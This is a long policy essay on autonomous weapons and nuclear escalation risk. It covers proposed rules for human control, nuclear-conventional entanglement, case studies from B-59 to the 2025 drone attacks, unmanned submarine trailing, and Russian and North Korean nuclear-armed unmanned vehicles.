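A government could order its unmanned vehicles to stay a set distance from an opponent's submarine bases, or require a national leader's approval before they went closer. Such a rule would be fairly easy to write and to check afterwards from a vehicle's logs. A ban on following missile submarines in the open ocean would protect them better but be much harder to apply, since a vehicle would have to identify a submarine before turning away. Navies also hunt attack submarines in the same waters to protect their own ships, and would be reluctant to leave.

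Human approval would not make the submarine any safer, so this firebreak is really a limit on forces.

### The case for a general rule on autonomous weapons

On 25 August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed a joint appeal for binding rules on autonomous weapons. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously. The appeal does not mention nuclear weapons.

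The legal argument for human control starts from attackers' existing duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and not to use weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Even a machine that reliably recognised enemy soldiers would also have to recognise when one was wounded or trying to surrender.

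The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others by type of target, area, duration and scale. A commander could therefore exercise control largely by setting limits in advance, without approving each shot. Getto is stricter and would require a human in the loop for any decision involving lethal force.

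The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also argues, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Suppose a drone wrongly selects and kills a family. The commander never chose them, the programmer had never heard of their village, and the operator had no chance to intervene. Michael Horowitz answers that existing law already makes the commander responsible. This works well if the commander was reckless, but if the drone had passed every test, a court might find nobody it could fairly punish.

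The moral objection is that it is wrong to reduce a person to sensor data and kill them based on that data, which Stop Killer Robots calls "digital dehumanisation". This objection applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. It won't persuade someone who thinks the victim's fate matters far more than the method, and neither side has much of an argument that could persuade the other.

All these arguments concern the people an attack may kill and who is accountable for it. Every one of them applies to a drone that kills villagers by mistake, even though the strike doesn't alarm a nuclear power. But they may not apply at all to a torpedo that correctly sinks a missile submarine within limits its commander set. The two groups' concerns are most alike in the first version of the appeal, which UN News (2023) reported. In it, Guterres and Spoljaric warned that autonomous weapons could make fighting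 seem less risky and so lower the threshold for war. That applies to war between any two countries, though war between nuclear powers would be the worst.

In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed two nuclear-armed states, Pakistan and China, among 40 supporters of new law, though China wanted to restrict only the weapons' use. In November 2026, nations meeting in Geneva agreed to two more years of work but did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

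According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the talks' September text dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Arms controllers have reason to regret this, because a navy that can't trace why its unmanned vehicle fired will struggle to convince a nuclear-armed opponent that the shot was an accident.

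### Delay, lost advantage and cheating

Stopping to ask a person takes time that a country may not have. Emil Michael gives the example of having 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile. Gillibrand's bill partly allows for this by exempting supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden attack, provided they fire at objects and not people.

The exemption is narrow. An interceptor guarding a whole country probably doesn't count as "local defense", and an unmanned vessel would not be allowed to defend itself autonomously because it has nobody aboard. For anything outside the exceptions, Congress would have to pass a resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years. That process is reasonable for a weapon years from service, but much less so for one that a navy suddenly needs in a war. The nuclear firebreaks cause less delay,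 since reading a warning from one system and acting on it in another takes seconds.

In May 2026 Michael told senators that the American lead over China in AI was six to 12 months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A lead that short makes any restriction seem likely to let China catch up. Ukraine does not fit this argument well. It relies heavily on drones in its war with Russia, yet LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported that it was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol on autonomous weapons. It may have expected Russia to block the protocol anyway.

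Being able to sink an opponent's missile submarines is a military advantage, but it is also dangerous because an opponent who fears losing them may launch their missiles early. A naval planner would answer that sinking them could save cities once a nuclear war had begun. Choosing between these arguments requires judging whether such a war can still be avoided, which nobody in a crisis would know.

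Vague wording is a more practical problem. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill of March 2026 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", wording that González calls a loophole. The same objection applies to "meaningful human control", a phrase many campaigners use. Gillibrand's list of permitted weapons is more precise, though its drafters could not foresee every weapon that might belong on it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considers the exceptions in both bills strict but concedes that a determined Pentagon would find a way round Congress.

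Rivals may also ignore the rules, and Getto accepts that American safeguards will achieve little if other countries race ahead without them. The ICRC argues that treaties have worked before, citing those on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and a protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. These precedents are only moderately encouraging, because blinding lasers were never as useful as autonomous drones are expected to be, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties.

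This objection is weaker against most of the nuclear firebreaks. Separating warning software from the launch system makes a country safer from its own software's mistakes whatever its rivals do, and so does testing. The benefit of leaving an opponent's submarines alone, however, depends on the opponent noticing and believing it.

### One operation under different rules

Suppose a country sends AI-managed drones against an enemy naval base used by missile submarines. The table's arms control column assumes a strict version of the limits near nuclear forces, which nobody has yet drafted. It also leaves out Kimball's separate support for binding human oversight of all autonomous weapons, to show what follows from the nuclear argument alone.

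| Part of the operation | Arms control rule | ICRC rule | Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed vehicles follow a missile submarine out to sea | Forbidden | Not covered | Allowed, perhaps after senior review |
| A drone selects and destroys a missile-warning radar | Forbidden | Allowed within set limits | Forbidden unless Congress approves the weapon |
| An officer selects a missile submarine and a torpedo sinks it | Forbidden, or a national leader's decision | Allowed | Allowed |
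| A drone selects and shoots guards at a depot with no nuclear role | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden unless Congress approves the weapon |
| Software selects nuclear targets in case the enemy retaliates | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |

To protect civilians, the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, military radars and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the time a drone reaches it, but a warship remains a military target. However, some of the targets least likely to turn out to be civilian are also the ones a nuclear-armed government most needs to keep, and radar is the clearest example. A navy that followed only the ICRC's rule would not use autonomous weapons against guards, but it could still use them against that government's submarines.

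## Can a conventional drone operation force a nuclear decision?

An officer in charge of drones has no authority over nuclear weapons, but a drone that attacks the wrong target could leave another country's leader deciding whether to use them. The sequence has four steps:

1. An unmanned system finds, follows or damages something linked to an opponent's nuclear forces, such as a missile submarine, a bomber or a warning radar.
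2. The opponent notices, and works out or guesses who is responsible.
3. Its officers conclude that its second-strike force may be in danger, from this attack or a later one.
4. Its leader must choose whether to wait, put nuclear forces on alert, threaten to use them or use them.

Someone on the attacking side authorised the operation, but nobody on that side authorised the choice in the last step. The authorisation may have been given days earlier and in general terms, as with the armed undersea vehicle that comes across a submarine on patrol. The sequence can stop at any step, because an attack can go unnoticed or look like an accident, and a frightened leader can still decide to wait. An operation can therefore force a nuclear decision without leading to a nuclear strike.

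### How nuclear and conventional forces become entangled

Much of the research on the third step comes from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses "entanglement" to cover both the sharing of equipment and bases between nuclear and conventional forces and the growing ability of conventional weapons to threaten nuclear forces directly. Its examples of sharing include China's DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and some American and Russian ports that host submarines with and without nuclear weapons.

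China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan attacks on entangled targets in a conventional war. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes on command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, when the attacker only wants to weaken the other side's conventional operations. For instance, Russia's warning radars also track objects in space, so they could help Russia attack satellites. If the United States destroyed the radars to protect its satellites, Russia would also lose part of its warning of a nuclear strike.

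How a country responds to such an attack depends on what it fears. Russia and China worry that a first strike, even a conventional one, could leave them with so few nuclear weapons that American missile defences could stop the rest. A government with that fear might send its mobile missiles into hiding or put bombers on alert, and the other side might mistake these steps for preparations to attack, a danger strategists call crisis instability.

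The United States has had less reason to fear losing its nuclear forces, but Acton and colleagues think it could misread an attack on its warning satellites. China might attack them only to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences, but Washington could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. American officials might also worry that if the war later turned nuclear, they would need the satellites to find and destroy enemy missiles before launch, so they might feel pressure to act while they still could.

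A hunt for attack submarines can look exactly like a hunt for missile submarines. Acton and colleagues expected unmanned vehicles to make this problem worse, because a navy with no crew at risk might use them more aggressively. Commanders would have the same incentive if a person steered the vehicles remotely. Better software would add to the problem by letting one navy run many more of these encounters at once, with nobody watching most of them.

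New conventional weapons can also make a nuclear warning system a target in a conventional war. Acton gives the example of long-range gliders, which fly through the upper atmosphere at several times the speed of sound. Warning satellites are probably the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia's warning satellites would have a new role in a conventional war, and American commanders would have a reason to attack them.

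Governments have reasons not to separate their nuclear and conventional forces. China may think that mixing the two kinds of missiles deters attacks on the conventional ones, and Russia would find separation expensive.

### Connecting the American command networks

The United States is deliberately connecting its nuclear and conventional command networks. In March 2022 the Pentagon published a strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an effort to pass data from any service's sensors to any service's weapons. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with JADC2, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Announces Classified JADC2 Implementation Plan, Unclassified Strategy*. Most of JADC2's AI is in the part called "make sense", where software organises and analyses incoming data for commanders, as Fujimoto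 and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

Admiral Charles Richard, then head of STRATCOM, told senators that month that nobody could keep nuclear and conventional command separate. "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that," he said, according to C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022). But Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior nuclear officer, said in July 2024 that the nuclear system had been "completely separate" when he was a lieutenant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The two men may have been referring to different equipment.

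Nuclear and conventional forces already share important hardware. American early-warning sensors detect both nuclear and conventional missile launches, according to Cortino and Murphy. The AEHF communications satellites serve both kinds of force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Attacks on such shared links are likely in a major war. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) opens by warning that adversaries want to impede or deny American command and control.

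Richard made the good argument that overlap with conventional networks gives nuclear orders more routes. Acton lists the loss of spare links since the Cold War among the causes of the danger, so extra routes should help. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) makes a similar point about space, where large constellations in low orbit could replace a few vulnerable satellites in high orbit, so that a president would still receive information after the loss of one satellite among several hundred.

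Integration could therefore make each incidental attack less serious while giving enemies more reasons to carry one out. It is hard to say which effect is larger without knowing which parts of the network the Pentagon intends to share. Richard said some nuclear parts must meet a higher standard than ordinary command systems. The work is also unfinished, and the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) still lists aligning nuclear modernisation with the wider programme among the challenges ahead.

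### The Soviet submarine B-59, 1962

The most famous case of a conventional operation nearly causing nuclear use happened without drones, on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships and aircraft were pursuing B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine with one nuclear torpedo, and used practice depth charges, small explosives meant to tell a submarine to surface. President Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the procedure, but they had not decided to put a nuclear weapon at risk. The Americans learned only much later how close the captain may have come to using the torpedo.

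B-59 surfaced that night because its batteries were exhausted. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard. He later described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. The National Security Archive (2022) published his recollections in English and also relies on an account by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. By Ketov's account, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment delayed Savitsky by blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

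This evidence is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Arkhipov never publicly said that Savitsky had considered using the torpedo, and those who did say so had not witnessed the exchange on the tower. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) gives a different account, told by Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept unit. Orlov said Savitsky shouted "We're going to blast them now!" while the submarine was still underwater, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and another officer, and surfaced.

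The four steps don't cover the danger in either version, because no national leader would have made the decision. The Archive notes that a Soviet captain was authorised to use his weapons in war. Savitsky could therefore have acted on a mistaken belief that war had started, out of fear for his own boat rather than for the Soviet Union's second-strike force.

He stopped partly because of luck and partly because an officer recognised a signal. People on the American side also helped. Orlov recalled that the pursuers slowed down when the submarine signalled that it was surfacing. An unmanned pursuer would need software that recognised such a signal and orders to back off when it did.

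### Drone attacks on Russian warning radars, 2024

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of the stations that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Satellite photographs showed damage at the station near Armavir, in southern Russia. A few days later a drone reached the area of the second station, near Orsk, well over 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, but apparently did little damage. Ukrainian intelligence sources claimed responsibility to reporters, but Kyiv has not said who approved the targets.

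The software probably only had to follow a route to coordinates that a person entered before launch, because a radar station doesn't move. Ukraine has not published details of the guidance.

An American official told *The Washington Post* that the United States had raised concerns with Kyiv, arguing that the stations had played no part in the war. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles. The Ukrainian argument is more plausible for Armavir, which covers the area around Crimea, than for Orsk, whose radar faces broadly south, away from the fighting. If Armavir did help Russia against Ukrainian missiles, it was the kind of shared target Acton described.

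The fear was that Russia would take the loss of a radar as preparation for an American nuclear strike. Under its 2020 nuclear policy, Russia might use nuclear weapons after an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response, which could include a warning station. But Russia continued the war with conventional weapons, and there is no public evidence that the attacks changed the readiness of its nuclear forces. It was holding exercises with short-range nuclear weapons at the time, but had announced them more than two weeks before the Armavir attack.

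### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 included the first large exchange of drones between two nuclear-armed states. It followed an attack in April that killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave the armed forces freedom to choose the method, targets and timing of a response. After India struck on 7 May, Pakistan's National Security Committee authorised its own forces to respond. So political leaders on both sides approved military action but, as far as is publicly known, left much of the target selection to officers.

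India used Israeli-made Harop drones, which circle an area before diving onto a target. Their manufacturer advertises them as having an operator in the loop. India said it had targeted Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore, and that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night. India's Akashteer network combined radar data and helped officers coordinate air defences. Neither government has published enough to show how often software selected a target without a person.

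The incident closest to nuclear command involved missiles, not drones. On 10 May India struck Nur Khan air base at Rawalpindi, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. That day Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees those forces. The defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place or was scheduled. The military's announcement may have been a nuclear signal, an attempt to get Washington's attention, or a result of confusion.

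A ceasefire followed within hours. Nuclear fears may have contributed, but the United States was also pressing both governments to stop, and each could claim to have made its point. There is no public evidence that a drone damaged any part of either side's nuclear forces.

### The attack on Russian bombers, June 2025

Ukraine came much closer to an actual nuclear force on 1 June 2025. Its security service, the SBU, smuggled small drones into Russia in wooden cabins carried by trucks, then launched 117 of them, by Ukraine's count, at air bases that housed long-range bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky supervised the operation, which the SBU had prepared for about 18 months. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around 10 of those.

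Some of the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons, but Russia was also using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. The attack therefore had a conventional military purpose, even though it also affected Russia's nuclear forces.

This case also has the clearest public account of what the software did. Operators flew the drones by remote control, partly over Russian mobile phone networks. According to the SBU, some drones that lost their signal switched to AI, which followed a planned route to a bomber that people had already chosen as the target, and the warhead then detonated automatically. Operators could no longer intervene once the signal was lost. This is tactical management under the usual division, although the bombers were part of a nuclear force.

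Russia had revised its nuclear policy in November 2024. The new text kept the clause about attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response, and listed drones among the weapons whose massed launch across the border could justify nuclear use. The June drones were launched from inside Russia, so the second clause did not clearly apply, but that would probably not have stopped a government looking for a pretext. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that he would have to respond. Days later Russia, which had been bombing Ukrainian cities for three years, launched a large missile and drone attack on them that its defence ministry described as retaliation.

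### What the restraint can tell us

Russia and Pakistan had alternatives to nuclear use and chose them. The 2025 attack on Russian bombers is especially good evidence that damaging a country's nuclear forces does not automatically lead to a nuclear response. Russia lost aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and could have cited its own policy to justify escalation, but it responded with conventional missiles.

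But losing some bombers did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, since most of its deployed strategic warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The Russian government could be furious about the attack without believing a disarming strike was about to follow. It would have had more trouble ruling that out if American drones had hit the same bases during a war with the United States.

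Four cases are also too few to estimate the risk of a rare event well. Even if they were independent and equally dangerous, the absence of nuclear use in all four would be statistically compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a risk of up to 53 percent in each. The true risk was surely far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from the details of the cases, not their number. None of the four involved an unmanned vehicle following a missile submarine, which would be a greater threat to a second-strike force.

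### Can unmanned vehicles follow missile submarines?

During the Cold War, crewed American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines so closely that, in one admiral's words, "we could do a body count". In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) quotes the remark but doubts that the United States could regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Missile submarines have become so quiet that in 2009 a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other.

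The search itself is hard. Suppose a vehicle needs 10 days to sweep an area completely and would certainly find a submarine that stayed still. A moving submarine may wander into water that the vehicle has already searched. The standard formula for a random search gives

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−search time ÷ time for one full sweep)

The chance of detection is 63 percent after 10 days, 95 percent after about 30 days and 99 percent after 46 days. It never reaches 100 percent, however long the search continues.

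This assumes a perfect sensor. Stefanick describes real searches as making thousands or millions of statistical decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, one false alarm per 100,000 would send the vehicle after ten nonexistent submarines every hour. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real submarines. People also struggle to tell submarines from noise. In a 1962 American cable about a suspected Soviet submarine, the writer described an attitude that had "changed from confidence to frustration to doubt", according to the National Security Archive.

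A vehicle that does find a submarine must then keep up with it. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. To work out the distance, a single vehicle has to manoeuvre more nimbly than its target and, over a long pursuit, go faster and keep going for longer. Several vehicles could compare directions instead, but they would have to communicate, which could reveal them. Stefanick thinks reliable covert trailing by unmanned vehicles is unlikely for a decade or two.

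One reason is that batteries still limit the endurance of most underwater drones, as Furgolle (2026) finds in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*. Higher speeds reduce endurance further, because the power needed for propulsion rises roughly with the cube of speed. A drone that doubles its speed drains its battery about eight times as fast and covers about a quarter of the distance, a problem that nuclear-powered submarines don't have.

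CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* takes a more worried view. It expects unmanned vehicles to use active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo. Active sonar can find a quiet submarine but also reveals the searcher's position, which matters less when the searcher has no crew. A navy could send a swarm of vehicles and accept losing some of them to keep constant watch.

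Stefanick argues that a submarine can usually hear active sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, and so can avoid it. This is a convincing argument that submarines would survive, but a less convincing one that the situation would stay stable. Even if a loud swarm of drones never catches the submarine, the crew will know that someone is hunting them and may report it to a government that is already nervous.

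Stefanick concludes that over the next 20 years new technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them for long periods. Russia and China keep theirs mostly in "bastions", protected waters near home where they can install seabed sensors, mines and unmanned vehicles. The longer a hunter searches there, the more time those sensors have to find it. If the defenders are three times as likely to detect the hunter on any given day as the hunter is to detect the submarine, they will make the first detection about 75 percent of the time. A submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer over the sensors. American submarines instead rely on hiding in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

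This argument rests on physics, geography and published technology, not on tests against real submarines, whose results would be secret. It also concerns whole fleets over a long war. A vehicle waiting outside a port could follow a submarine as it left, without having to search for it. A government may also feel threatened even if its fleet is safe. In 2018 the American commander in the Pacific said that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered", and Stefanick cites a 2020 article by Bradford Dismukes reporting that the US Navy was considering attacks on Russian submarines in their bastions. Officers in Beijing or Moscow who hear such statements may see an ordinary hunt for attack submarines as the start of a campaign against their missile submarines.

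### Supervising a vehicle that reports every 12 hours

According to Furgolle, long-range broadband communication through seawater is unrealistic with current technology. Very low frequency radio penetrates a few tens of metres but needs antennas far too long for a small vehicle. A vehicle can raise a mast, tow an antenna near the surface or release a buoy, but Furgolle considers none of these particularly suitable for small vehicles.

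Suppose a vehicle reports every 12 hours and meets a submarine for 20 minutes. If the encounter is equally likely to begin at any point between reports, then

chance of a scheduled report during the encounter = 20 minutes ÷ 720 minutes ≈ 2.8 percent

In the other 97 percent of cases, the encounter ends before headquarters hears about it, on average nearly six hours earlier. Even a report that arrives during the encounter may come too late. If officers need five minutes to read it and send an answer, it must arrive in the first 15 minutes, which cuts the chance of stopping anything to about 2.1 percent.

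The figures are invented, but it is easy to see what changing them would do.

| Time between reports | 20-minute encounter | 2-hour encounter | 6-hour encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2.8% | 17% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 8.3% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 33% | 100% | 100% |

A supervisor therefore has a fair chance of ending a long pursuit but almost no chance of stopping a quick attack. More frequent reports would help, but each time the vehicle rises towards the surface to report, it could be detected or lose the submarine. The important decisions about a quick attack have to be made in the orders given before the vehicle leaves.

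### Orders that could replace a supervisor

The most useful order is probably one that limits where the vehicle may go. Suppose its software identifies 95 percent of submarines correctly and it may fire only at those labelled as attack submarines. In open ocean, 95 of every 100 submarines it meets might be attack submarines, and about one shot in 360 would be at a missile submarine. In a bastion where half the submarines carried missiles, it would be one in 20. Keeping the vehicle out of the bastion would therefore make this error about 18 times rarer with the same software.

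Commanders could also forbid the vehicle to fire at any submarine until a person approved that particular attack. The vehicle would release a buoy or come up to report the contact, then wait for an answer. The submarine would often be gone by the time the answer came. A navy might accept that during a crisis but not in a war, when an attack submarine that escaped could sink one of its ships.

Neither order stops a vehicle from alarming a submarine by following it. To reduce that risk, commanders could limit how long the vehicle may pursue any contact, ban active sonar near bastions, and require it to withdraw if it hears a recognised warning signal. They could also order it to treat every doubtful contact as a missile submarine. The opponent would not know about these orders, but the submarine's crew would at least notice the vehicle leave.

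Permission to fire should also expire. A vehicle that last heard from headquarters 11 hours ago is acting on information that old, and India and Pakistan went from striking each other's air bases to a ceasefire in less time than that. Without a time limit, the vehicle could sink a submarine half a day after a ceasefire. If permission lapsed after two hours unless headquarters renewed it, a vehicle that makes contact every 12 hours would be unable to attack for the last 10 hours of each cycle.

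## Nuclear weapons carried by unmanned vehicles

If a conventional torpedo's permission to fire lapses after two hours, the navy that sent it loses at most the chance to hit a target. But a nuclear weapon built for retaliation may have to work after everyone who could renew its permission is dead. An unmanned vehicle might carry such a weapon for hours or days before the attack.

Ballistic missiles carry no crew, but nobody can recall them after launch, so deciding to launch one means deciding to attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes launch platforms, such as bombers and submarines, from delivery vehicles, such as missiles and torpedoes. Platforms can return from patrol, and nuclear states have so far kept people aboard them, while delivery vehicles travel one way. A nuclear-armed drone would be a platform without a crew, and a delivery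 vehicle that can wait near its target could leave its submarine before anyone had decided to attack.

### Russia's Poseidon torpedo

Poseidon, formerly called Status-6, is a 24-metre nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as a response to American missile defences and a weapon against ports and aircraft carrier groups.

Poseidon's latest reported test was in October 2025. Putin said that a submarine launched the vehicle with its booster engine and that, for the first time, the reactor then started and ran "for a certain period of time", as Nilsen (2026) reports in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. His account describes a propulsion test and does not mention distance, steering, evasion or communications. In May 2026 Putin said that work on Poseidon was in its "final stage", according to TASS's *Russia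 gradually develops nuclear forces*.

The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of the class that Russia designed for Poseidon, left port for sea trials on 17 August 2026. The navy had expected it in 2020. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons but must pass its trials before the navy accepts it, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*. An older submarine, the *Belgorod*, has carried Poseidon for tests, so Russia might be able to fire one from it in an emergency.

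Writers often call Poseidon "autonomous", which may mean only that nobody steers it. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian article suggesting that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, and the naval analyst H.I. Sutton, who expected its route planning to be simple because simple software is more reliable. In 2019 they found no evidence that it could choose its own target, and Putin's account of the 2025 test provides none.

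Russia has not explained whether or how Poseidon receives orders after launch. Its reported maximum depth is 1,000 metres, so like other underwater vehicles it would have to come up or trail an antenna to receive a recall order by radio.

### Russia's Burevestnik missile

Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says has unlimited range. On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, told Putin that it had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The defence ministry released no video, but the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported that Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight.

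The missile's earlier test record was poor. Russia had tested it at least 13 times by 2019, with two partial successes, according to Western estimates cited in Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. An explosion linked to the programme killed five nuclear specialists in August 2019.

Gerasimov also said in October 2025 that testing was complete. Ten months later, both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles in flight, were at an airfield on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. A Norwegian analyst told The Insider that this might mean another test (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026). The aircraft are evidence of preparations, not of a launch, but they suggest that Gerasimov's statement was premature.

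Burevestnik's range is better supported by evidence than its autonomy. Russia says that the missile's 2025 flight included manoeuvres to avoid air defences, but a missile following a preprogrammed route could make the same manoeuvres. It is not publicly known whether Burevestnik can accept a new target or a recall order in flight. A radio link would be easier to maintain with a missile in the air than with an underwater vehicle. Very long range would let the missile circle for many hours before attacking, though Russia has not shown that it intends to use the missile this way.

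### North Korea's Haeil drone

North Korean state media announced the Haeil, an underwater drone, in March 2023. They said it had cruised for more than 59 hours before its test warhead exploded, and that it could destroy naval groups and ports. In April they reported that a version called Haeil-2 had travelled a simulated distance of 1,000 kilometres in just over 71 hours, an average of about 14 kilometres an hour. In January 2024 North Korea announced a test of another version, Haeil-5-23, but gave no time or distance.

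South Korea's military thought the 2023 claims were probably exaggerated or invented. North Korea has displayed large torpedo-shaped vehicles, but nobody outside the country has shown that they carry working nuclear warheads. Their communications and software are unknown. A vehicle that slow could follow a fixed course with fairly simple navigation equipment, so three days of travel is not evidence of AI.

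The table compares travel times. Horowitz and colleagues calculated those for Poseidon, assuming a speed of 70 knots (130 kilometres an hour).

| Weapon and journey | Time from launch to arrival |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes |
| Poseidon, from near Bermuda to New York | Over 10 hours |
| Burevestnik, 14,000 km at its reported speed | About 15 hours |
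| Poseidon, from the Denmark Strait to New York | About 41 hours |
| Poseidon, from the Barents Sea to New York | About 57 hours |
| Haeil-2, 1,000 km at its claimed speed | About 71 hours |

El Cronista reports that Poseidon may have a top speed of 100 knots, which would shorten the journey from the Barents Sea to 40 hours. A weapon this slow would be safer than a ballistic missile if leaders could reliably recall it, since they would have a day or two to change their minds. Without reliable recall, it is more dangerous, because even in 40 hours two governments could agree to end a war while the weapon is still on its way to a city.

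### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Perimeter system let leaders set conditions for retaliation in advance without putting the weapons on slow vehicles. Horowitz and colleagues, who rely on interviews with former Soviet officers and later accounts, describe what would happen once leaders had switched it on:

1. Sensors looked for the light, radiation, ground shocks and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
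2. If they found any, the system checked whether it still had communications with the military's General Staff.
3. If no order to halt came within a set period, which accounts put at between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.
4. If the officers chose to act, they launched rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the missile silos.

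Leaders set the conditions under which a handful of officers would gain the power to start a nuclear attack, and the machine determined whether and when those conditions had been met. The officers could refuse to launch, but they would have had little independent information, and their orders and training presumably favoured launching.

The evidence is not firm. Some former officials said the Soviet Union studied or built such a system but never put it into service. Several others said it was active but were unclear about how much of it was automatic.

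Soviet leaders also kept Perimeter secret, even though secrecy would seem to weaken a deterrent. According to former officers, its purpose was to calm the leaders themselves. A leader who trusted that retaliation would follow could wait when a warning was ambiguous, instead of launching before the missiles were lost. Automating a later step may therefore have made a hasty human decision less likely. But if the sensors had falsely indicated a nuclear attack while communications were down, only the duty officers could have prevented a nuclear war.

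A nuclear-armed unmanned vehicle with stored instructions would resemble Perimeter, but without officers in a bunker who could refuse to launch. Leaders would set the launch conditions, and software would check whether they had been met.

### Why insecure states may accept the risk

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country is more likely to use risky automation in its nuclear forces when it fears losing the missiles, leaders or command links it needs to retaliate. A country that is sure it could retaliate after any attack has little reason to add automated systems that can fail in ways their designers did not foresee. In 2007, for example, a software fault disabled navigation and some communications on eight American F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line.

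In a hypothetical case, one state thinks its retaliation has a 95% chance of working, and another puts its own chance at 40%. Automation could raise the first state's chance by at most 5 percentage points and the second's by up to 60. Both might run the same risk of an accidental launch, but only the second is likely to think the risk worthwhile.

The three weapons fit this argument fairly well. Putin tied Poseidon to American missile defences, and TASS traces Burevestnik to America's 2001 withdrawal from the treaty that limited such defences. North Korea has a small arsenal and much stronger enemies. Its 2022 nuclear law requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine, but the law reflects the same fear of losing the leadership.

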